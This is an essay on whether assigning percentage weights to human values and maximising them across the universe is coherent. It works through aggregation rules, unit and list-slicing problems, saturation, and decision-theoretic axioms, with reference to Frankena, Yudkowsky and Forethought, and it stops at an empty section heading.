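# Giving human values numerical weights and filling the universe in those proportions: is the bad feeling an objection?

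## The thought experiment and what it assumes

Value theory is the branch of ethics concerned with which things are good and how good they are. Some philosophers think only one thing, such as pleasure, makes a world good. Others think there are many separate goods, so they also have to ask how much of each a world should contain.

The weights proposal is deliberately crude. We would list everything that humans value, give each item a percentage, and turn all the matter and energy within reach into those goods in those proportions. Many people who hear it feel that something essential is missing but have trouble saying what. The dispute is over whether that feeling counts as an objection.

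It helps to have one concrete case. Suppose the list gives love 50%, adventure 30% and knowledge 20%. The figures are illustrative: they come from no measurement, and three goods stand in for what would be a much longer list. (A percentage could be a multiplier in a formula or a share of the finished world. These are different things, and the difference will matter later.) The proposal packs five steps together:

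1. **A finite list.** Someone writes down the goods and then stops.
2. **A number for each item.** Love gets 0.5, adventure 0.3, knowledge 0.2.
3. **A formula that joins the numbers.** The simplest one multiplies the amount of each good by its number and adds the results: V = 0.5L + 0.3A + 0.2K, where L, A and K are the amounts of love, adventure and knowledge.
4. **Maximisation.** Of all the worlds within reach, pick the one with the highest V.
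5. **Filling the universe.** Do this with everything, everywhere.

A person can accept some of these steps and reject the others. A city council that scores housing plans on cost, daylight and noise takes the first three, and usually the fourth, and nobody is disturbed by it.

### Where the materials come from

William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (1973) has a ready-made list, in eighteen entries, of things that philosophers had put forward as good for their own sake. They include life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, justice, freedom, security and a good reputation. Love, friendship and cooperation form a single entry, and "adventure and novelty" is another.

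The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates what "for their own sake" means with an example. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something about which we can only say that it just is good, and that thing is good for its own sake. According to the encyclopedia, almost every philosopher who has asked what is good in this sense would find their answer on Frankena's list.

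Frankena offered his entries as candidates, not as a recipe, and he noted that they overlap and that others could be added. He also thought that only the experience of these things is good in itself. On his view, a truth that nobody knows has no such value, but knowing it does. So the 20% for knowledge in the example has to include knowers, and a library with nobody to read it would not count.

The list then spread from textbooks to arguments about artificial intelligence. It appears on the AI Alignment Forum as *William Frankena's list of terminal values* ("terminal" is the usual word there for things valued in themselves). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used the list in *Complexity of value* to support the thesis that human value has no short description. Someone who had to write down a machine's goals once and for all, with no chance for the machine to consult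 humans afterwards, would need a great deal of information to get acceptable results.

Yudkowsky thinks most attempts to shorten the list by reducing one value to another fail in the same way as the claim that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. An agent that promotes happiness but has little power might well promote freedom, since a bit more freedom tends to make people a bit happier. A very powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. If that outcome looks worse than a free and happy world, then freedom matters for more than the happiness it brings.

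He divides the thesis into three claims. Human values contain many independent facts. No elegant principle compresses them. And they are fragile, meaning that a description with a small part missing may lose nearly all the value. His illustration of fragility is a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness: a machine working from 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value, where one would have hoped for 95%. (The missing part might be the requirement that somebody is there to experience it.)

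The first two claims favour the weights proposal over any plan with a single goal, because they are reasons to have a list of values. Fragility counts against the proposal, because it would be a reason to fear that a list with one entry missing is hardly better than no list. The 0% is a possibility Yudkowsky describes, not a result anyone has obtained, so it settles little by itself. But it does show that "love 50%" specifies less than it seems to. In another of his examples, someone tries to explain worthwhile happiness to a machine, which suggests in turn tiny reward-receiving programs, a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and a person in a simulated world. Each suggestion fits everything the machine has been told so far. "Love" would presumably need at least as much explaining.

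The last ingredient is *tiling*, which means turning all available matter into copies of one pattern or a few. The idea began with imagined machines that have a trivial goal. The AI Alignment Forum entry on the "squiggle maximizer" credits Yudkowsky, on the Extropians mailing list, with the first mention of an AI that makes as many tiny molecular squiggles as it can. The better-known version makes paperclips. If each object scores one point, the copies end up small and identical, because any resources used to make an object bigger or more interesting than the minimum could have gone into making more objects.

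Nobody thinks a universe of paperclips is good, so the idea became philosophically interesting when people replaced the paperclips with something that might be valuable. Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, for computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. He reasoned that the Sun puts out far more energy than life on Earth uses, that efficient computers could run something like an animal's nervous system on much less energy than an animal needs, and that a program built only for pleasure could use even less. For someone who counts only pleasure and pain, if a civilisation spent even a modest part of its resources on hedonium, all human and animal life would be negligible by comparison.

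In *Science AMA series*, Bostrom combined the two ideas in describing an AI that would "tile the universe with hedonium". Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* contains the stronger claim that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, seem committed to converting all accessible matter, including people and animals, into "relatively homogeneous" bliss.

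### Why the proposal looks better than hedonium

The usual complaint about hedonium is that it leaves things out. In Bostrom's passage, quoted at greater length in the collection *Hedonium*, the AI drops every mental faculty that pleasure does not strictly need, and might simulate the brain's reward circuitry and little else. There would be no love, because there would be nobody to love, and there would be nothing to discover.

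G. E. Moore had made much the same complaint in 1912. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked readers to compare a world containing only pleasure with one that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Someone who believes that only pleasure is good has to prefer the first, which Moore found absurd. The argument is still used today. LessWrong's entry on hedonium notes that people who dislike the prospect cite it as evidence that human values do not all reduce to happiness.

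The weights proposal allows for all of this. If love is missing, a proponent can add it, and if half the universe seems too little for love, they can raise its weight. With a list of values as long as Frankena's, a critic could name any entry and find it in the finished world in vast amounts.

The bad feeling about the 50/30/20 world is more interesting than the one about hedonium, because people can't explain it by saying that the world lacks love, as they can with hedonium. Either the problem is how the plan treats the goods, or the feeling was never a good guide to what was missing.

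### A conversation that got stuck

A chat of 7 April 2022 shows how this kind of discussion tends to go. Johannes published it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum as *What should we optimize*, and the other speaker appears as Jason. Johannes wants to maximise positive experiences and minimise negative ones. He says he cannot see what would be wrong with painlessly killing all humans and replacing them with happier beings. He does not hold this as a fixed goal, and part of him prefers a world where people change only if they wish to, but the conclusion seems to him to follow. He therefore asks Jason for an argument against the idea itself, not just a report that Jason would not want it.

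Jason replies that no such argument is possible, for or against. "It comes down to values," he says. Johannes values good experience, while Jason values coexistence and not destroying what already exists. Jason says neither of them is right, because every argument has to start from some values and the universe does not supply any.

Jason has a point. An *intuition*, in the sense philosophers usually give the word, is a judgement that a person does not infer from other judgements. It simply seems true that replacing everyone would be terrible. An *argument* gives premises and shows that a conclusion follows from them. Premises need support too, and the chain of "what's good about that?" has to stop somewhere, so arguments about value end up resting on judgements that nobody has argued for. According to Frankena, Moore and others regarded these as self-evident. He thought one could reflect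 carefully on what is good in itself without making so strong a claim. (Whether intuitions are evidence of anything is a harder question, and nothing here depends on it yet.)

But argument can still be useful, as the chat shows. Earlier, Jason had compared Johannes's plan to *Brave New World* and called it a dystopia. Johannes pointed out that the society in that novel does very well on coexistence, so coexistence could not be all that Jason cared about. Jason answered that freedom is "the flipside of respect", which brought in something his stated values had left out. Without using any premise that Jason rejected, Johannes compared two of Jason's judgements and showed that the stated value did not explain both.

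Jason and Johannes also came close to the weights proposal. Jason says that he can mostly agree if human values are added, and Johannes says that his goal could be combined with other values in more or less any way one likes. Jason objects that a combined goal is no longer the same goal, and that optimisation is dangerous for just this reason. He then disputes whether experiences are positive or negative at all, and they don't discuss the combined goal further. The weights proposal uses that idea, with the critic's own values already on the list, so "it comes down to values" no longer ends the discussion. If Jason still dislikes the result, he must dislike something about the list, the numbers, the formula, the maximising or the filling.

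### Five complaints in place of one

The feeling that the outcome is wrong is a reaction to all five steps together, which makes it hard to test. A better approach is to change one step, keep the other four the same, and see whether the feeling changes.

The first complaint is that the list leaves something out. If a critic misses music, we can give it 5% and take that from adventure's share. If that satisfies her, she was objecting to this particular list. If she then thinks of wilderness, and after that of something else, her real objection may be to closing any list. Wilderness is a serious example, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the value of natural environments as a conspicuous gap in Frankena's entries.

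The objection "You can't put a number on love" is about the second step, and people mean two things by it. They may think that 50% is the wrong number and that another, such as 60%, might be right. Or they may think that no number could be right, because love and adventure do not share a scale. Frankena offers some support for each view. He doubted that one fixed order of goods suits everybody, since some lives seem to need more adventure and others more security. He also held that contentment and beatitude differ in kind, and concluded that a purely quantitative calculus of value is impossible. Plato and W. D. Ross had ranked the goods on their lists, but a ranking does not show how much adventure would make up for a lost friendship. People can disagree about the numbers even when there are only two quantities. In the comments under the Reflective Disequilibrium post, one reader grants for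 the sake of argument that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, and says he would still care more about the pain.

A different objection to the formula is that the goods belong together, and adding them up separately loses something. We can test this by keeping the list and the numbers but changing the rule, for instance by requiring every life to contain all three goods. Frankena thought a good life needs a pattern as well as contents. He cites A. N. Whitehead, who wanted novelty and adventure to alternate with continuity and tradition in some rhythm. The sum V = 0.5L + 0.3A + 0.2K has no term for rhythm, so it gives the same total whether a life's adventures come between quiet years or all in one exhausting decade.

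The thought experiment also assumes maximisation. Someone could use V to compare two worlds and still settle for one that is good enough, but a maximiser insists on the highest V and will use up anything that earns no points to get it. Jason seems to have had this in mind when he told Johannes that "anything that optimizes is exclusive by definition!" He partly takes this back a little later, observing that almost any action affects others and that merely using energy leaves less for them. So exclusion comes in degrees, and maximisation is the extreme case. One can test whether maximisation causes the bad feeling by picturing a world that reaches 50/30/20 because its inhabitants happened to choose those things, with nobody steering them. If that world seems fine, the problem was the steering.

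Filling the universe raises two separate worries. One is sameness, with the same easily produced pattern of love repeated across galaxies (philosophers discuss this as the problem of monoculture). The other is displacement, because the plan needs matter and some of that matter currently makes up people. Restricting the plan to galaxies where nothing lives would remove the displacement but leave the sameness. Jason's stated value was coexistence, so on that value alone he should have very little objection to the restricted plan. He says as much himself. He thinks people who value only coexistence could hardly act at all unless they lived very far apart in outer space, and even there they would be using up energy that somebody else might have wanted.

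## What a set of weights tells a maximiser to build

A planner told to maximise these values must aim for the highest-scoring world within reach, whereas one told to realise them in these proportions must produce the listed mixture, whatever it scores. A planner can follow both instructions only if the highest-scoring world happens to have that mixture, and under the simple sum it almost never does.

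To see why, suppose the planner has 100 units of a resource such as energy. Making a unit of love takes 2 of them, and making a unit of adventure or knowledge takes 1. The weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. What the planner should build now depends on the *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. At least three such rules are fair readings of "love 50%, adventure 30%, knowledge 20%", and they lead to three different universes.

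### Adding: adventure takes everything

The first rule is the sum V = 0.5L + 0.3A + 0.2K. A unit of love adds 0.5 to the total but takes 2 units of resource, so each unit of resource spent on love yields 0.25. Adventure yields 0.30 and knowledge 0.20. Moving one unit of resource from love to adventure therefore raises V by 0.05, and moving one from knowledge raises it by 0.10. The hundredth unit of adventure adds as much as the first, so the maximiser puts all 100 units of resource into adventure, for a total of 30. A planner who split the resources 50/30/20 would get 25 units of love, 30 of adventure and 20 of knowledge, for a total of 25.5.

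If a good has weight w and takes p units of resource to make, each unit of resource used on it yields w/p units of value. A maximiser therefore uses all its resources on the good with the highest w/p. Love gets nothing, even though it has the largest weight on the list, because another good has a higher w/p.

Here "50% love" is part of an exchange rate, in which one unit of love is worth 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, units of adventure. If a unit of love takes 2 units of resource to produce, love yields less value per unit of resource than adventure does. If it took only 1.6, love would yield 0.3125 per unit of resource, and the planner would switch the entire universe from adventure to love. A 50/30/20 split would be among the best options only if the resources needed per unit of the three values were in the ratio 5:3:2, and then every other way of using up the resources would score just as well.

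Adding more goods to the list doesn't help. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, makes the general point in its essay *No Easy Eutopia*. On any view where each parcel of resources contributes to the total value independently, some single arrangement of matter gives the most value per unit of resource, and the best outcome repeats it as often as possible. The essay leaves open what the arrangement would be. It might be as big as a planet with a long history, or it might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) extends the conclusion to every theory that judges a world only by how well off its inhabitants are. With fixed resources, such a theory recommends making the most efficient kind of life over and over. (Whether repetition is a loss is a separate question.) So someone who adopted the weighted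 list to avoid hedonium, and then added up the goods, could still end up with a universe made of one thing.

### Two rules that keep a mixture

The second rule multiplies instead of adding, and uses the weights as exponents:

V = L^0.5 × A^0.3 × K^0.2

Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas function. A 1% increase in love raises V by about 0.5%, however much love there already is. Suppose the planner is spending s on love. One more unit of resource increases the amount of love by a fraction 1/s, and so increases V by a fraction of about 0.5/s. The best plan makes the last unit of resource equally productive everywhere, because otherwise it would pay to move some. That gives

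0.5/s(love) = 0.3/s(adventure) = 0.2/s(knowledge),

and with 100 units to spend, the only solution is 50, 30 and 20. The planner gets 25 units of love, 30 of adventure and 20 of knowledge.

The amount spent on each good no longer depends on prices. If the price of love doubled, the planner would still spend 50 on it and get 12.5 units. "50% love" now means half the budget. Counted in units, love makes up only a third of the finished world (25 of 75), and adventure is the most common good.

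This rule gives the proportions that the weights proposal seems to promise, but it also makes the strong claim that V is zero whenever any one good is zero. The all-adventure universe, which was the best under addition, is now worth as much as an empty one. Forethought uses a product of this kind, with factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, to explain how one flaw could ruin an otherwise wonderful future. In its toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034.

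The third rule is harsher still:

V = min(L/0.5, A/0.3, K/0.2)

We divide each amount by its weight and take the smallest result as the score. Economists call this a Leontief function, and the standard example is shoes, where a spare left shoe is no use without a right one. Raising one result above the smallest adds nothing to the score, so the planner makes all three equal to some value t. Then L = 0.5t, A = 0.3t and K = 0.2t, and the total resources used are 2(0.5t) + 0.3t + 0.2t = 1.5t. Setting that to 100 gives t = 66.7, so the planner builds 33.3 units of love, 20 of adventure and 13.3 of knowledge. Love makes up half of the units but takes two-thirds of the resources, because each unit needs twice as much as a unit of adventure or knowledge. If it needed four times as much, love would take 80%.

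| Rule | Amounts (love, adventure, knowledge) | Spending | What "50% love" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 100, 0 | An exchange rate against the other goods |
| Product of powers | 25, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 | Half the budget |
| Minimum | 33.3, 20, 13.3 | 66.7, 20, 13.3 | Half the units produced |

The same ambiguity arises in the debate about *moral uncertainty*, or what to do when you aren't sure which moral theory is right. The percentages there are *credences*, or degrees of belief in each theory. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores an approach in which each theory has an imaginary agent who receives resources in proportion to your credence and may then bargain with the others. A theory with 50% credence therefore gets half the resources before any bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*,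 instead use credences as exponents in a product, which is the same algebra as the second rule above.

One of their examples shows that even maximising the product gives the listed proportions only under certain conditions. The example has two theories and two options. The first option scores 1 by one theory and 0 by the other, and the second does the reverse. If mixtures are allowed and zero is the fallback, the product is highest when the options are mixed in proportion to the credences, so a 60/40 split in belief gives a 60/40 mixture. But if there is also a third option that scores 0.7 by both theories, then for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7 the product is highest when that option gets everything.

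If we replace theories with goods, the third option might be a couple exploring a new planet together, which provides both love and adventure. The derivation of 50/30/20 assumed the planner produces each good separately. When goods come in bundles, quite different weights can lead to the same world.

### Hours or days

I have not said what a unit of love is.

In a weighted sum, "love 50%" means nothing without a unit for measuring love, so anyone who assigns that weight should also state the unit.

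Suppose we measured love in days, and each day took 2 units of resource. If we switch to hours, each hour takes 2/24. If the weight stays at 0.5, a unit of resource used for love yields 6 instead of 0.25, and the planner fills the universe with love instead of adventure, even though nobody's values have changed. To preserve the original judgement, we have to divide love's weight by 24, which gives about 0.021. If we then rescale the three weights to add up to 100%, they become love 4%, adventure 57.6% and knowledge 38.4%. These express the same preferences as 50/30/20 did, so a reader who finds the first list romantic and the second cold is reacting to the choice of unit.

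The minimum rule has the same defect, since "half the units" depends on what counts as a unit. The product avoids this defect because replacing L with 24L multiplies the score of every possible world by the square root of 24, or about 4.9, which leaves the worlds' ranking unchanged.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that their own rule's answer also doesn't depend on the scale used for each theory's scores. This is attractive because the main rival approach, which adds up the theories' scores weighted by credence, makes sense only if a unit of value in one theory can be compared with a unit in another. They still tentatively conclude that their approach is worse overall than at least one version of the rival.

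The product also needs its own convention for where to put zero. In the bargaining version, scores are measured from a "disagreement point", which is what each party would get if talks failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit it is unclear what that should be when the bargaining between theories is only a metaphor. The choice changes how the budget is divided. Suppose the first 10 units of love are a bare minimum and only love beyond them counts. The planner spends 20 on the minimum and divides the remaining 80 in the usual proportions, with 40 going to love and 24 and 16 to the other two values. Love therefore gets 60% of the whole budget, even though its exponent is 0.5.

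We could try to avoid the units problem in a sum by giving every value the same range, from 0 for the worst case to 1 for the best. Forethought considers a version of this for averaging across moral views, with extinction at 0 and the best achievable future at 1. But the best achievable future depends on the size of the reachable universe, which cosmologists began to realise around the 1920s was over a billion times larger than people had thought. For a view on which value grows with resources and has no ceiling, this discovery made the best future vastly better, so any fixed improvement became a tiny fraction of the range. Someone using this scale would therefore have had to give that view less than a billionth of its former influence over the same practical choices. Forethought calls this absurd, which seems right.

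### One love or two

The entries on the list are also a choice. In the earlier weighted sum, adventure received all the resources. Suppose someone replaces "adventure 30%" with "travel 15%" and "discovery 15%". Each still takes 1 unit of resource to build, so each now yields 0.15 per unit of resource, compared with 0.25 for love. The planner therefore builds 50 units of love and no travel or discovery.

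The mistake is treating a multiplier as a share. Travel and discovery should each have kept the full 0.3. The weights would then add up to 130%, which is harmless in a weighted sum, but someone told to make the list total 100% is quite likely to divide the 0.3 between them.

Exponents can be divided more safely. If romantic love and friendship get 0.25 each, the planner allots 25 to each and love as a whole still gets 50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the corresponding property of their rule *clone independence*. Two identical copies of a theory have the same influence as one copy with their combined credence, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). They contrast this with "my favourite theory", which means acting on whichever theory you find most likely. Someone with credences of 40%, 35% and 25% would follow the first theory, but if they split it into two versions at 20% each, they would have to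 follow the 35% theory instead. When every good takes the same resources per unit, the weighted sum gives everything to the good with the largest weight, so dividing a weight can change the winner in the same way.

But romantic love and friendship aren't identical copies. If they are separate factors in a product, a universe full of friends but with no lovers scores zero. The number of entries also matters if the list-maker gives each one the same exponent, which is tempting when there is no obvious reason to do otherwise. Frankena's single entry for love, friendship and cooperation would get 1/18 of the budget (5.6%). Splitting it into three would make a list of twenty and give the same goods 15%.

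*A Formula for Fun*, a 2026 post that began as a joke, shows how much damage slicing can do. It tries to write one person's hopes for the far future as a formula. The formula gives less credit for experiences that repeat earlier ones, rather than dividing the future by percentages, so it needs a rule for when two experiences count as the same. The post then imagines an adversary who controls only that rule and leaves all the stated values unchanged.

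If the adversary makes the rule coarse, nearly everything counts as a repeat, and the best plan is "a sparse and tasteful museum", with a few masterpieces realised once each and the rest of space left empty. If the rule is fine enough, the discount never applies because nothing counts as a repeat. The formula becomes a plain sum again, and the planner tiles the universe with barely happy near-duplicates. If the rule is inconsistent, a few experiences in rotation can count as new forever. And if differences that take few resources to produce count as large, the planner fills the universe with variations of that kind.

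The post suggests some repairs. Comparing each new experience with the whole region already explored stops the rotation. Judging a world by both a lumper's rule and a splitter's rule guards against both extremes. The formula could also credit the development of a lasting mind instead of single experiences, though the post concedes that an adversary might then fake development in throwaway minds. I think the most useful suggestion is to stop treating the sameness rule as bookkeeping.

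Deciding whether a thousand sunsets count as one good or a thousand is a moral judgement, and someone who lists "love" as a single entry has already made a similar judgement.

### A good that never runs out

The last difficulty is scale. The rules so far treated every good on the list alike, but some goods might *saturate*, meaning that each further unit adds less and the total approaches a ceiling, while others go on paying at the same rate forever. Take

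V = 0.9(1 − e^(−x/10)) + 0.001y

and let both goods cost 1. However much x there is, it can never contribute more than 0.9. The other good, y, adds a steady 0.001 per unit.

The first unit of x adds about 0.09, some ninety times what a unit of y adds. The marginal value of x is 0.09e^(−x/10), which falls as x grows. It reaches 0.001, the value of a unit of y, when e^(x/10) = 90, so at x = 10 ln 90, or about 45 units. The planner therefore builds only x up to that point and only y after it.

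| Budget | x | y | Share going to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 45 | 955 | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 45 | 999,955 | 0.0045% |

Lowering y's weight barely helps. If we divide it by a thousand, x gets about 114 units out of the million and y gets the rest. Each time we divide y's weight by ten, x gains only 23 units. With a large enough budget, almost everything goes to the good that never saturates, however small its weight.

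This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer the weights from human choices. A person with 40 units to spend would never buy any y, and might sincerely report that y hardly matters to her. With a budget of a million units, the same preferences produce a universe that is more than 99.99% y. Her choices at the smaller scale can't show whether she values y a little or not at all, yet at the larger scale that difference determines nearly everything about the outcome.

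But x's 45 units still supply 0.89 of a possible 0.9, about 99% of all the value x could ever contribute. If the formula is right, a universe that seems to have almost no x in it is missing almost none of x's value, and how much of the universe each value fills is a poor guide to how much value is missing.

The result also depends on where the curve bends, which here is at around 10 units. If it bent only after ten billion, a budget of a million would stay on the nearly straight part, and we would again have a weighted sum with a single winner. Forethought makes this point about views that put a ceiling on the value of the universe as a whole. Humanity can probably change that total only slightly, and any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a small enough stretch, so in practice these views work as if there were no ceiling.

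### Choosing a formula

Only some formulas give fixed proportions. The product gives fixed shares of spending if the planner can buy the goods separately and zero is in the right place. The minimum gives fixed shares of output once someone has chosen the units. The plain sum gives neither, and if one good saturates while another doesn't, the proportions change with the budget.

A proponent could drop the formula and tell the planner to divide resources 50/30/20. That instruction is coherent, but it gives up on maximising and needs some other defence. Why should love get half the resources when they might do more good elsewhere? Any answer involves a view about how much a loss of love matters when there is more adventure to offset it, which is what a formula specifies. People who agree on every percentage can still disagree about this. Someone who adds the goods believes that enough adventure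 can make up for there being no love at all. Someone who multiplies them denies this, but accepts trades as long as some of each good remains. Someone who takes the minimum thinks that extra adventure is worth nothing until there is more love to go with it.

One commenter made a similar complaint about *A Formula for Fun*, which set aside what fun is and asked how to aggregate it. The commenter replied that the definition is the hard part, and that it has to include how fun adds up across times and populations. Another doubted that most ethical outlooks fit such a formula at all. Someone who cares about the story of a life, or about projects that people keep choosing as they go along, may not be trying to maximise any total over space and time. For that person, the decision to use any formula is already a contested claim about value.

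## The case that weighing values is harmless

People who think the bad feeling is a mistake argue that numerical weights only make explicit the trade-offs everybody already makes, and that people dislike seeing those trade-offs written down. Someone who distrusts formulas, for example, still has to decide how to divide August between her parents and Patagonia. If she spends two weeks in Patagonia but would not have spent four, her choice already implies roughly how she weighs family against adventure.

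Yudkowsky argues in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008) that any value worth thinking about must be worth trading against others, since thinking about it takes time that could serve those others. He criticizes people who insist that no sum of money is worth a human life and then drive an extra mile to save $10. If one value had strict priority, the rest would never affect a decision. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with an example about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm. If that law had strict priority, some tiny risk to somebody would always decide what a robot did, and the other two laws would never affect its behaviour. The same would be true of a person who put love strictly above adventure. Almost any journey makes some small difference to somebody she loves, so that difference would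 decide whether she went, however good the journey was.

### What the theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that seems to turn this observation into mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out. It concerns someone who compares lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

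- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she finds B at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger gamble, with everything else unchanged, never makes the gamble worse.

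Her preferences satisfy all four if and only if some function gives each outcome a number such that she always ranks lotteries by *expected utility*. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results.

The encyclopedia uses three holiday destinations to show where the numbers come from, and the same method works for ways of spending a year. Suppose a woman likes a year alone at home least, a year's expedition more, and a year with her family most. We assign 0 to the worst year and 1 to the best. If she is indifferent between the expedition and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the family year and a 1/4 chance of the year alone, the expedition gets 0.75, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 0.75.

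We can't conclude that the expedition has 75% of the value of the family year, because that percentage depends on the scale. If we had scored the worst year 1 and the best 5, the expedition would have scored 4, which is 80% of the top score. Whichever numbers we choose for the worst and best years, the expedition lies three quarters of the way up from the year alone to the year with her family. The theorem does supply numbers, but they are not the percentages on the list.

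The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns numbers to whole outcomes, such as a year with everything that happens in it. It has no separate term for the love in that year, so it doesn't show that love is a quantity. A planner could rank lotteries by the expected value of the weighted sum, the product or the minimum of the amounts of each value, and any of these would satisfy the four axioms. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer a mixed universe to one that is all adventure.

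The theorem also deals with only one person at a time. Two people can rank every lottery in the same way even though one finds the best outcomes wonderful and the other finds them merely the least bad. A list of what humans value therefore needs a way to combine different people's preferences, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Some of the axioms are open to doubt. Many people think they would refuse any gamble between death and a $10 gain, however small the risk of death, which would violate continuity. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. This is also a good reply to anyone who thinks love is infinitely more valuable than adventure, since most people accept small risks to their relationships when they take a job in another town.

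In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais introduced a counterexample to independence that is harder to dismiss. In the encyclopedia's version, someone will draw one of 100 tickets. You can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or you can have $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. If the prize on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. The 66 tickets pay the same whichever option you choose, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function over the prizes fits both choices. Yudkowsky thinks the switch shows only that brains are bad at multiplying. The usual defence of the switch is that winning nothing is worse when you could have had $2,400 for certain. If that is right, the value of an outcome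 depends partly on what else you could have had, and a proponent of weights has to include that in the description of the outcome.

### Paying to end up where you started

The usual argument for obeying such axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has offered you a full professorship at $5,000. You would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays much better. You would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and you would prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, you have your original contract and are $60 poorer, and the dean can offer you the same exchanges again.

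A person who preferred family to travel, travel to study and study to family would also be unable to give them weights, because no set of numbers can represent preferences that go in a circle. Her inability looks like a fault in her preferences rather than a sign of their depth.

Gustafsson acknowledges that the simple version of the argument fails if you know in advance which trades are coming, because you can reason backwards from the last one. Once you hold the associate contract, you will pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the associate contract therefore means ending up with the full professorship minus some money, and you prefer the assistant post to that. So you make the first exchange and stop. Gustafsson argues that other versions of the pump work even against people who use foresight. He also notes that the loss can be of anything you care about, not just money.

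Even a successful argument against circles leaves completeness to defend. Someone who has no view on whether love or adventure is better has a gap in her preferences, not a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two more people becoming literate and two more people reaching the age of sixty: it is questionable whether anyone has to be able to compare these. If "preferring" just means choosing, completeness comes free, because the woman with the free August must do something with it. But then the number records what she did, and she may never have judged that it was better. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements, and many of them deny that rationality requires one about every pair of options. (Gustafsson thinks a money-pump argument can support completeness as well.)

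A common compromise, from Richard Jeffrey, is that a rational person may have gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without contradicting herself. This doesn't help the proposal much. She could usually fill a gap in several ways, each with its own numbers, so a planner who wrote down one set would be making part of it up.

### Bad functions

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the formula leaves out what matters. Yudkowsky answers in *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) that a utility function can have as many terms as we like. Love can have its own term, since a mother does not love her daughter as a means to some further end.

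Yudkowsky's post criticises people who think they have found the one simple goal that a superintelligent machine would need. In one example, someone proposes maximising complexity. When Yudkowsky asks what would happen to a mother's love, this person replies that the relationship between parent and child is complex, so the machine would encourage it. Yudkowsky points out that a machine maximising complexity would also look for anything *more* complex. Someone who valued only complexity should be willing to say that a mother's love would lose its value if it became simpler. The proposer instead recommends complexity because it leads to love, which shows that love is what he cares about.

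A more complex function can meet many objections. If the weighted sum ignores how a life unfolds, we can score whole life stories instead of totals. If a critic objects to someone steering the universe, we can give the full score only to worlds that their inhabitants chose. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. So anything a critic can name as missing belongs in the description, and the function can take account of it.

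This is a good answer to someone who objects to using numbers at all. But it doesn't defend the short list of percentages that made the weights proposal distinctive. A function over complete histories of the universe need not contain any percentages, and nobody knows how to write it. Yudkowsky, who thinks human values are fragile, warns in this post that a superintelligence with all of them except one could produce something worse than death. His example is Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", a dystopia about people who have lost control of their own lives. So the reply "You are only objecting to a bad function" is true, but the 50/30/20 formula is a bad function.

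One commenter on the post defends short lists of values. They try to reduce their own morality to as few explicit values as possible, then look for places where the short version and their actual morality disagree. Often, though not always, they find that the morality needs changing. This seems sensible for a person, who can side with either the list or their own judgement when the two conflict, but a planner that has only the list cannot do it. Another commenter objects that an agent maximising a fixed function will never knowingly change that function, and adding terms does not solve this.

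Yudkowsky accepts that the value of a single event may be complex but wants the arithmetic over many events to be simple. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* he holds that music is worth more than the pleasure it gives, that he would rather somebody had the joy of composing it, and that its value may be more complicated still. But when multiplying by quantities and probabilities, he thinks three lives count as one plus one plus one, however many other people exist elsewhere in the universe. The argument is persuasive for rescues, since it would be odd if saving a child did less good because more children were safe elsewhere. But he limits it himself when he writes, "Where music is concerned, I care about the journey." A separate argument is needed to show that the ten-billionth performance of a sonata should count in full, as the weighted sum counts it and as he counts the ten-billionth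 rescue.

### Rainbows and gnomes

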